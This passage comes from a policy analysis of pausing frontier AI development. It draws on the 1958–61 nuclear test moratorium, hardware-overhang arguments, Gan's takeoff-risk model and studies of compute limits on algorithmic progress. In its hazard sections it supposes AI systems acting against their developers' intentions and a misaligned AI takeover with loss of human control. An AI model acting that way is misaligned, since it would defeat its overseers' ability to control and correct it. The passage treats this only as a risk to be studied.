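When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States was better prepared to test in Nevada than in the Pacific. By August the AEC had eight to ten Nevada sites fit for full-scale explosions and had kept most of its experienced staff, partly because of other programmes, including research on detecting underground explosions. Overseas, the United States had disbanded its testing organisation and more or less dismantled the sites. The military task force for Pacific tests ceased to exist on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet resumption. As a result, the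 United States could test underground within two weeks of that resumption but could not test in the Pacific until the following spring.

Officials held back preparations because they worried that visible drilling would suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. For the same reason, the AEC quietly charged some of the work to the detection research. When reporters toured the Nevada site in July and described the tunnels anyway, Livermore's John Foster suggested that the AEC now had less reason to hold back. But the AEC kept to its instructions to do nothing the press could pick up. At the end of August it had still not authorised drilling new vertical holes or bought the extra cable the tests would need.

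The Soviet government had no comparable press to worry about. It gained by choosing when to resume testing and by being the only side testing in the atmosphere for about two months. A lasting military advantage is harder to show. The Panofsky panel had concluded shortly before the resumption that the United States had no urgent technical need to test, and the United States conducted more tests in 1962 than in any other year. But Bradbury had warned Kennedy that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States if it tested in the atmosphere while the Americans tested only underground, which was the situation in the autumn of 1961.

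Ogle's book makes unreadiness look very damaging, but that lesson should be treated with some caution. John Foster, who wrote the foreword, had pressed Kennedy to resume testing immediately. The book's editors had all worked with Ogle, and one of them, Westervelt, co-wrote the report on hydronuclear experiments. These people knew the subject better than anyone, but they also had reason to want permanent readiness. The delays and shortages that the book documents are more convincing than the broader claim that the country was in danger.

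Neither side wanted the blame for ending the halt. In a July 1961 Gallup poll, Americans favoured resuming tests unilaterally by more than two to one, yet Kennedy held back. On 1 September, before news of the first Soviet test, Bradbury reported that his senior staff thought it would be "insane" to be tricked into testing first. Khrushchev had told his scientists that an American resumption would free them to try their bomb. This reluctance may have prolonged the moratorium, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests. Kennedy complained that the neutral countries hardly protested.

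### From the moratorium to the treaty

The halt kept three powers from full-scale testing for 34 months and prevented the fallout those tests would have produced. It also gave designers time to discover that some existing weapons might be unsafe. Los Alamos could modify the stockpile of one of those weapons because it had tested a safer version at full yield before the moratorium. After a bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, the high explosive in two of its four bombs detonated without any nuclear explosion. By Thorn and Westervelt's estimate, the modification had made a sizeable nuclear explosion over a thousand times less likely. Researchers could also find the danger in the other weapon, which was about to enter production, but they could not finish repairing it without full-scale tests, which the moratorium banned.

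The moratorium's relation to the Partial Test Ban Treaty is less direct. The Geneva talks sought a ban on all tests and failed mainly over inspections. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan offered a ban on atmospheric tests, which existing instruments could detect without inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union ignored the offer. In August 1963, after both sides had completed large test series, it signed the treaty with the United States and Britain. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed underground tests.

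The moratorium probably made that bargain easier for the Americans to accept. During the halt, the AEC had come to believe that nobody would allow it to test in the atmosphere again, and it had invested in tunnels. Underground testing continued at a high rate. The United States held 45 tests of its own in 1964, the first full year under the treaty, compared with 32 in 1957. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but weapons development continued.

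The United States also drew a lesson about readiness. Safeguard C, an undertaking that accompanied the treaty, committed it to stay prepared to resume the kinds of testing it had given up. An official responsible for that programme suggested the study that became Ogle's history. But according to the history's 1985 foreword, underground testing preserved only a small fraction of what resuming atmospheric tests would require.

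### Limits of the comparison

The number of nuclear tests does not measure weapons capability, because tests had different purposes. One might check a safety feature, another might study what an explosion does to a radar, and the largest was partly a demonstration. Test counts therefore can't show how much the halt delayed Soviet or American weapons development. AI capability can be measured more directly, because anyone with access to a new system can test it on the same tasks as an old one.

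Nuclear weapons also could not help design their successors. Designers had better calculation methods by 1961 than in 1958, but people still did the work, so its pace depended on how many the laboratories employed. Existing AI systems could speed up the design of new ones during a halt, so the stock of untried designs might grow much faster than it did at Los Alamos.

The United States lost time in 1961 because it lacked test holes, cable and a Pacific task force, and because buying them would have attracted attention. A large AI developer, by contrast, would already have its chips installed. Unless the rules required their removal or close monitoring, the developer would be about as ready on the last day of a halt as the Soviet Union was in August 1961, without having to build anything in secret.

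## A one-year pause while chips keep accumulating

AI developers could end a halt with more chips than they had when it began. By 2023, this possibility had become an argument against halting at all, and the argument had two versions.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that the company should move fast because of the hardware needed to run AI systems, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his argument, if developers always build the strongest systems they can, running those systems will take up nearly all of the world's computing hardware. A single breakthrough then couldn't release thousands of powerful AIs at once, because there would be no spare chips to run them on,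 and society would have time to adapt.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, aimed her version at proposals for a legal pause. Most of them would have stopped large training runs but not chip research, since consumer electronics and much scientific work depend on the same kinds of chip. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate it would grow sixteenfold in ten years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could put that whole gain into training, and capabilities would rise quickly and fairly abruptly. Belrose thought lifting it gradually would only partly help, because the chips legally available for training would still improve faster than without a pause. She also doubted that governments would keep to a careful schedule.

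### Replies to the hardware argument

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that keeping every chip busy would not make progress gradual. An AI that occupied a large share of the world's hardware might be clever enough to find algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter AIs run much faster. They see plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human body about as much as a large light bulb. If training needs most of the chips, then finishing a training run also frees those chips to run many copies of the AI. Both points count against Altman's version, because they describe a sudden surplus that arises without a halt. They don't refute Belrose's version, since a jump that could happen anyway might still be larger after a halt.

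They also hold that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, needs serial effort, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones and adding people or computers does not shorten the sequence. If so, a one-year pause has value even when faster progress follows it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, and takes this as a sign that the argument was only an excuse. His building is evidence about his motives more than about the argument. Chips that go straight into use are not an overhang, although a larger world stock leaves more room for the sudden increase in the number of AIs that he said he wanted to avoid.

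Other critics question whether chips would keep accumulating. Like Heninger, they expect a halt to deter investors and staff, and they add that chipmakers, who plan around expected sales, might spend less on new designs and factories. Chips were already scarce in 2023 without a halt, which these critics take as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom. They also ask how long developers would need to use up a stockpile. The jump leaves researchers less time with advanced systems only if developers use up the spare chips much faster than the same progress would have happened anyway.

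Defenders of the hardware argument answer that the shortage may only reflect how long factories take to build. Chipmakers have many customers besides the few companies that train frontier models, and demand for running existing models would probably keep growing during a halt on training. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument for a halt of about a year, because companies would still need chips to serve customers and orders placed before the halt would still arrive. The critics have a better case for a halt that lasts many years with no end in sight.

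### A model of the takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled how growing compute would affect a pause. The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff, which begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A capability index runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and each level in between counts as a milestone. At full speed, meaning with no regulation and the usual division of compute, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

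Research speed depends on the compute the developer gives to research and on the quality of the models that help with it. Speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The developer's total compute doubles every six months, whatever the rules on training. Better models make research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start, on the same compute.

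Together these make progress slow at first and very fast near the end. Compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, which by itself makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Better models multiply that speed by ten, making research about 28 times as fast overall. The developer takes about 15 months to reach the middle of the capability range and only about three more to cross the rest.

In this scenario, the developer stops all capabilities research for a year. The frontier stays where it is, but the chip stock keeps growing. When the pause ends, the developer again gives half of its compute to research. Because the stock is larger, that half supports more research than it did before the pause.

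### When each milestone arrives

The formula for the new dates uses these symbols, with all times in months from the start of the takeoff.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | the month in which the pause starts |
| δ | the length of the pause |
| t₀ | the month in which a given milestone arrives without a pause |
| tₚ | the month in which the same milestone arrives with a pause |
| γ | the monthly growth rate of research speed due to extra compute alone |
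| C | the research work that the developer forgoes during the pause |

Compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so growth in compute alone doubles research speed every 12 months. The monthly growth rate γ is (ln 2)/12, or about 0.058, and e^(γt) equals 2^(t/12).

Getting from one capability level to another takes a certain amount of research work, given the quality of the models available along the way. The amount is the same whenever the developer does it. Without a pause, the work between the frozen level and a later milestone runs from month z to month t₀, and its amount is proportional to e^(γt₀) − e^(γz). With a pause, the same work runs from month z + δ to month tₚ, and its amount is proportional to e^(γtₚ) − e^(γ(z+δ)). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

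e^(γtₚ) = e^(γt₀) + C, with C = e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1).

Better models speed up research, but this doesn't change how much of the delay survives, as long as the takeoff still lasts 18 months. The speedup depends only on the capability level, and both paths pass through the same levels.

If a 12-month pause begins at the start, z = 0 and C = 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. Without the pause, the last milestone would have arrived in month 18, and 2^(18/12) is about 2.83. Adding C gives 3.83, which 2^(t/12) reaches at month 23.2, so the pause delays the end of the takeoff by about 5.2 months. If the same pause starts at month 12, C = 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, the sum is 4.83, and the last milestone arrives at month 27.3, about 9.3 months late. Gan reports the 5.2-month delay; the 9.3-month delay and the figures in the next two tables are calculated from the formula.

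The delay to the milestone depends only on how many months of full-speed progress separate it from the frozen level. The starting date of the pause matters only if it changes that number.

| Full-speed progress between the pause and the milestone | Delay after a 12-month pause | Speed on reaching the milestone, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 9.3 months | 1.7 times |
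| 12 months | 7.0 months | 1.5 times |
| 18 months | 5.2 months | 1.35 times |

In this model, research restarts at twice its old speed because compute has quadrupled. The advantage then shrinks, because the developer would soon have had the extra chips anyway. Capabilities do not leap overnight. After a pause at the start, the whole takeoff takes 11.2 months instead of 18, and the upper half of the capability range takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. After a pause at month 12, the upper half takes about 1.7 months. The drop from 18 months to 11.2 is not drastic, which gives some support to critics who say the harm depends on how fast developers absorb the spare chips. The shortening of the upper half is harder to dismiss, because that stretch was already very short.

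The pause also takes a full year off the developer's lead over its rivals. The developer reaches the level just above the frozen one 12 months late, and a rival could overtake it at that level even if the last milestone slips by only 5.2 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's frontier stopped. A country that paused at the start of the takeoff would therefore lose that whole lead, while delaying the last milestone by less than half a year. Gan also considers a developer that puts a smaller share of its compute into research after the restart, so that every milestone stays exactly a year late.

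### If fewer chips arrive

This model represents the dispute over chip investment with a single number, the growth of compute during the pause. The table keeps the 12-month pause at the start and assumes that compute goes back to doubling every six months afterward.

| Growth of compute during the pause | Delay of the last milestone |
|---|---|
| Fourfold, Gan's assumption | 5.2 months |
| Twofold | 8.4 months |
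| 1.3-fold, a year at Belrose's rate | 10.5 months |
| None | 12 months |

Belrose's rate is the rise in computing power per dollar, so the third row assumes that compute grows only because chips improve, while spending stays flat. Most of Gan's fourfold increase comes from buying and installing more chips, which a halt on training could discourage. If a pause halved the pace of that expansion, so that compute doubled over the year, the last milestone would be 8.4 months late. The critics need to show only a moderate fall in investment, since that would be enough to preserve most of the delay.

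The square root assumption matters about as much. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute and the takeoff still lasted 18 months, the same pause would delay the last milestone by only 2.8 months. If speed rose with the fourth root of compute, the delay would be 7.6 months. Gan uses the square root as an illustration, not an estimate, and nobody has measured how research speed depends on compute in a company where AI systems do most of the work.

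### Danger from having a system and from building the next one

A shorter delay does not by itself make a pause harmful. The effect on risk depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which has two sources.

State hazard is the danger of having an AI system of a given capability in operation. It accumulates month by month, because the longer people use a system, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions, as it might. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard transition risk. Binder's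 monthly danger is the background risk of a world that does not yet have superintelligence, while Gan's comes from the AI systems themselves.

A developer that slows down spends more months at each level and so accumulates more state hazard, but its step hazard stays the same because it covers the same distance. During a pause, only state hazard continues to accumulate.

Gan adds the monthly hazards over the takeoff into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, so H = 1.386. Gan splits H equally between state hazard and step hazard.

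In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause or after it, because development is faster after the restart. During the pause, people keep using the weakest system of the takeoff, which has a hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the year adds only about 0.028 to H. After the restart, the developer passes through the later levels, where operating a system is most dangerous, faster than it would have without the pause. This lowers H by 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 brings the probability of catastrophe down from 75 to about 70.3 percent.

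The accumulated chips cause this result. If compute did not grow during the pause, nothing would speed up afterwards, and the same year of waiting would raise the probability by about 0.7 points (arithmetic). A developer that slows down steadily does not get this benefit either. Gan finds that a limit on research compute that spreads the takeoff over 30 months raises the probability by 5.4 points if safety research is useless.

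Later pauses do worse because the system in use during the wait is more dangerous. The risk added during the wait rises steeply with the starting date, while the reduction in risk afterwards changes little. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8. The table shows the change in risk alongside the delay. The delays, except the 5.2 months, and the middle figure for risk are calculated from Gan's formulas.

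| Start of the 12-month pause | Delay of the last milestone | Change in the probability of catastrophe, if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 5.2 months | −4.7 points |
| Month 12 | 9.3 months | −1.4 points |
| Month 15 | 10.6 months | +7.7 points |

The pauses that delay the last milestone longest also help least or do harm. Starting late adds the most time before that milestone, but on these assumptions a dangerous system would already exist throughout the one-year pause.

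When safety research works, catch-up growth after the pause reduces the pause's benefit. If the developer moves its research compute into safety work during the pause and then returns to its usual pattern, which brings faster progress, the probability of catastrophe falls by 54.8 percentage points at the best starting date, to about 20 percent. If the developer instead repeats its old path at the old pace after the pause, the probability falls by 60.2 points. In the model, safety knowledge builds up each month, and the faster path reaches the last milestone about six months sooner, so researchers have learned less by the time the most dangerous systems appear. Faster progress helps slightly when those extra months of research would have been useless.

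### When speed itself is dangerous

The fall of 4.7 points depends on the assumption that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed. A developer that advances twice as fast then faces twice the monthly step hazard for half as many months, so the total step hazard stays the same. Gan says the real worry about overhang is the case where danger rises faster than speed, which would increase the total.

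Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the same trade-off for technology in general. They conclude that once any risky technology exists, the rate of growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), gives one reason that matches Gan's: faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology. But they also consider a hazard that is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper), meaning that each further increase in speed adds more danger than the one before. Faster growth then raises the risk of transition, so going faster is not always safer. The safest speed can still be above zero if standing still carries some risk.

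Suppose that in Gan's scenario the monthly step hazard rises with the square of speed, scaled so that a full-speed takeoff is exactly as dangerous as before. A developer that crosses a level twice as fast spends half the time there at four times the monthly danger, so it faces twice the total danger at that level. After a 12-month pause at the start, the developer moves between 2 and 1.35 times as fast as it would have without the pause. The extra step hazard adds about 0.287 to H, more than the 0.173 that the pause otherwise removes, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 77.7 percent.

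The two effects cancel if the hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. These figures are arithmetic on Gan's assumptions, and any other case would need new inputs. They show that the sign of the result depends on the exponent, for which there is no evidence. The exponent could be above one because testers fail to keep up, or because a developer that trains its next model before anyone has understood the last one may carry the same mistake into both. Nobody knows whether such effects are strong enough to raise it to 1.6.

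Bostrom (2026) also warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and according to Gan he counts a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. But Bostrom prefers a different timing from the one Gan's simplest case favours. He judges timing by the interests of people now alive, who lose years of life while they wait for the medicine that superintelligence might bring. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Gan's break-even at month 12.8 seems to count against pausing that late.

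Much of the disagreement is about what safety researchers can learn from weaker systems. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies at the end. If no catch-up growth follows the pause, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Waiting until then reduces risk by 47.9 points, modestly more than the 44.8 points from an immediate pause. Higher productivity alone leaves the best date at the start, and loss of knowledge alone moves it only to month 2.1, for a negligible gain.

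### Judgments in place of measurements

Gan says the scenario's numbers are judgments, not estimates. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year that a rival would need to catch up. Gan chose the square root, the tenfold boost from better models and the even split between state and step hazard, and placed three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range. The six-month doubling has more support because it follows the historical growth of training compute. But applying that growth rate to all the compute a company owns, during a year when the law forbids its largest training runs, is also a judgment.

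The length of the takeoff is one of the least certain inputs. Gan cites forecasts with medians between 9 and 18 months, but the forecasters give a 10% chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years in one case and 15.5 years in another. With a 36-month takeoff, a pause at the start still lowers the risk when safety research achieves nothing, but by only 2.3 points, and the break-even moves to month 30. The delay of the last milestone falls to about 2 months (arithmetic), because the developer has longer to catch up. With a 9-month takeoff, the delay would be about 8.1 months. A pause therefore keeps most of its delay when progress would otherwise have been fastest.

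The 75 percent is high compared with other estimates. One forecasting group that Gan cites put the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and median answers in surveys of AI researchers lie between 5 and 10 percent. If every part of the risk scales down in proportion, the early pause lowers a 25 percent risk by about 2.7 percentage points and a 10 percent risk by about 1.2 (this report's calculation).

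The 4.7-point figure also depends on assuming that the risk is 75 percent even if safety research is useless. Gan's main calibration assumes that such research provides substantial protection. If that protection is removed and the underlying dangers stay the same, the risk at full speed is 99.6 percent, and the early pause lowers it by less than half a point.

The size of the effect depends almost directly on how the danger is split between the two hazards. If all of it came from taking steps to stronger systems, the early pause would change nothing. If all of it came from having systems in operation, the fall would be about 10 points instead of 4.7 (arithmetic). To use this result, a regulator would need to know which kind of danger dominates, and incidents with today's systems are weak evidence of how dangerous the step to a much stronger one would be.

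In the model, only chips accumulate during the pause. The developer stops all dedicated capability research, and nobody finds better algorithms, publicly or secretly. Any such progress would bring every later milestone closer. Gan partly relaxes this assumption in a variant where a fifth of the compute spent on safety research also advances capability. In that variant, a pause that puts the freed compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48.7 percentage points instead of 54.8.

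## Research under a compute limit: past innovations and Chinese developers

Researchers could still test ideas on small models during a real halt on large training runs, unlike in Gan's model. Unused methods would therefore accumulate along with chips. How many would accumulate depends mainly on how much computing power research needs, and the findings of relevant studies conflict.

### What past innovations cost

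*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to make discoveries that developers now rely on. Barnett also wrote *The Closing Window* and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling was written.

The study starts from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong open models whose developers described their training in detail. Barnett listed 36 innovations that went into their pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining used to take up nearly all training compute. Some of the innovations are parts of the network, such as the transformer. Others are ways to split text into units, store numbers with fewer digits, or spread one run across many chips.

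For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how many operations per second the chips could perform. The 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, mostly because they do the same mathematics faster and researchers can check them in a few steps. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, the work on ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory load across chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

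Barnett then asked which innovations would have fit under a cap on total FLOP. A count from his published estimates gives these results:

| Cap on total FLOP | Model that took roughly this much to train | Innovations that fit under the cap, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | GPT-1 (2018) | 12 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | GPT-2 (2019) | 21 |
| 3.2 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) | 35 |

Barnett reports that about half of the past innovations could have been developed under the GPT-2 compute cap, and a similar share under a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

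The draft treaty's limits would have blocked even less. All 36 innovations fit under its 10²⁴ ceiling, and 24 of them under 10²², the level at which a run would need approval. Each figure is the total for all the runs in a paper, so the individual runs were smaller still. Barnett gives the hardware for 23 innovations, and 16 of those needed no more than the 16 H100-equivalents that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities. Most of any slowdown in algorithmic progress would therefore have to come from the treaty's restrictions on research. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

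However, among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. All eight innovations dated 2024 would have exceeded the GPT-2 cap. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress. Part of the trend may only reflect researchers using whatever chips they have, since compute use rises with the hardware available.

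Barnett's method underestimates the compute that past innovations took. It counts only published experiments, so it misses failed ones, the earlier work that each paper built on, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep to themselves. It also misses much of the later testing that showed whether a method still worked in a large model. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that take less compute to find.

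### A model in which ideas need compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption. It forecasts AI systems' time horizon, as defined by the research organisation METR. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew exponentially.

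In their model, capability depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, improves according to an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute that a developer spends on experiments, λ is how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Training compute and algorithms then both grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon. When the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, using estimates for OpenAI.

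Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. They project that the first system to succeed at month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept to its past trend.

Their evidence supports only part of the model. They used two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute across about four orders of magnitude, as the model predicts. This shows what extra compute does for a fixed method, but it does not test whether experiments are the bottleneck in discovering new methods, which is where they disagree with Barnett.

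The same equation gives an estimate of the reserve after a two-year halt. If experimental compute stops growing, efficiency after *t* years is (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β) times its starting level, where *g* is its initial growth rate. The table assumes that efficiency was growing threefold a year before the halt (*g* = ln 3, or about 1.1). It also uses an estimate for OpenAI, cited by Whitfill and colleagues, that λ/β is about 0.95. The last column assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan does.

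| Experimental compute during a two-year halt | Gain in efficiency if research speed is proportional to compute (λ = 1) | Gain if speed rises with the square root of compute (λ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Stays at its starting level | 3.1-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Drops at once to a tenth | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |

If governments kept experimental compute flat, the earlier upper bound of a 144-fold rise in effective compute would fall to between 50-fold and 70-fold.

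Which row applies depends on how the halt treats experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went into experiments, and studies of Chinese companies found similar ratios. A ban on the largest runs could therefore leave most research compute untouched and free more chips for research. That would put developers in the top row or above it, unless the ban also covered many of their larger experiments. The model of Whitfill and colleagues gives good reason to expect a general compute shortage to slow algorithmic progress, but much weaker reason to expect a ceiling on individual runs to do so.

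### Whether small experiments find what works at scale

Researchers who can run many small experiments may still be unable to tell which methods will matter in a large model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how far this is true in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, swapped out modern components to measure how much compute each one saved, and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

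They attribute this to some methods saving more compute as models grow. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it largely replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they estimated a 352-fold advantage. The transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

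The extrapolation is long because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But when they varied the difference in scaling by 25 percent in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains.

This supports Epoch AI's point that researchers who cannot run large experiments may overlook some of the best methods, and Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from the paper that past apparent gains would have been far smaller if compute had not grown. A halt might therefore slow algorithmic progress more than Barnett's counts imply.

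Some of these methods would still pass small tests and be added to the reserve. The transformer's original experiments would have fit easily under a GPT-2-sized cap. Researchers under that cap would have seen a useful but limited compute saving, and the much larger saving would have appeared only when someone was allowed to train a large model. Methods already published would also remain available, even if the rules forbade their use.

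Better evidence would have to come from the companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research is "not publicly established". Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive. They suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of staff and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. They also suggest measuring efficiency at several scales. A record of how often methods that worked in small tests also worked in large models would be even more direct evidence.

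AI systems that do research could also change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in training compute or human labour, which is close to the situation a halt would create. By their rough calculation, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the recent gain at about 9 percent a point. Even that estimate relies on a survey in which Anthropic engineers said AI made them four times as productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. On these figures a cap would still hold back progress, but the researchers expect the gain per point to rise. A training ceiling would not stop developers from running AI models for internal coding, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that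 the share of its research compute spent this way had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that capability gains depend more on algorithms if growth in training compute slows. The rate of algorithmic progress then largely determines how much a halt delays capabilities. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for that rate.

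Most of the familiar estimates of algorithmic progress are near the low end of the range. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining efficiency improves about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three closely agreeing sources, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold yearly gain for training as a whole, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain for the whole process at tenfold a year.

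The highest figure, about 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark, the author looked for models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The author used the trend over time to estimate a rate of improvement for each score, then averaged the rates using weights chosen by judgment. A few unusual models strongly influenced the average. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the author replied that score levels without those models still showed gains of 16 to 26 times a year.

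Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Pretraining estimates leave out later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred. Estimates also vary with model scale. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's rates as 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The choice of baseline matters too. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one sequence of models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM and not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Public estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are also uncertain.

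The 60-fold figure also measures something different, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability. Some of that saving may come from learning from stronger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If a study counts only the student's compute, that looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, even though training the teacher also took compute.

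The table shows what each rate would add up to over a two-year halt if it continued unchanged.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Reserve after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training, by time horizon | 3.5-fold | 12-fold |
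| Epoch AI | The whole process | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| MIRI | Reaching a level others have already reached | 60-fold | 3,600-fold |

Barnett notes that frontier models in 2025 took 10 to 100 times as much compute as a 10²⁴ cap would allow. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, developers under that cap would need about two years to match the bottom of that range and more than four to match the top. If it improved 60-fold a year, they would need about 7 to 13 months. A two-year halt therefore looks fairly effective at the lower rate, but at the higher rate developers could legally match the 2025 frontier well before it ended.

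The 60-fold rate would not apply beyond the frozen frontier, however, because developers would have no stronger models to learn from. The estimates between 3-fold and 10-fold are a better guide there, and they already include the effect of growing compute. A reserve of about 10 to 100 times after two years is therefore plausible if research compute keeps growing. If the halt also limits research compute, a gain of 3 or 4 times is more likely.

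### What a ceiling on training leaves free

Efficiency estimates miss some of the ways a finished model can improve. One is reasoning training, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer reinforces the attempts that lead to correct answers. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. According to an Epoch AI article written with Google DeepMind staff, DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10 percent to 71 percent on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students. The reasoning training took about one-fifth as much compute as pretraining.

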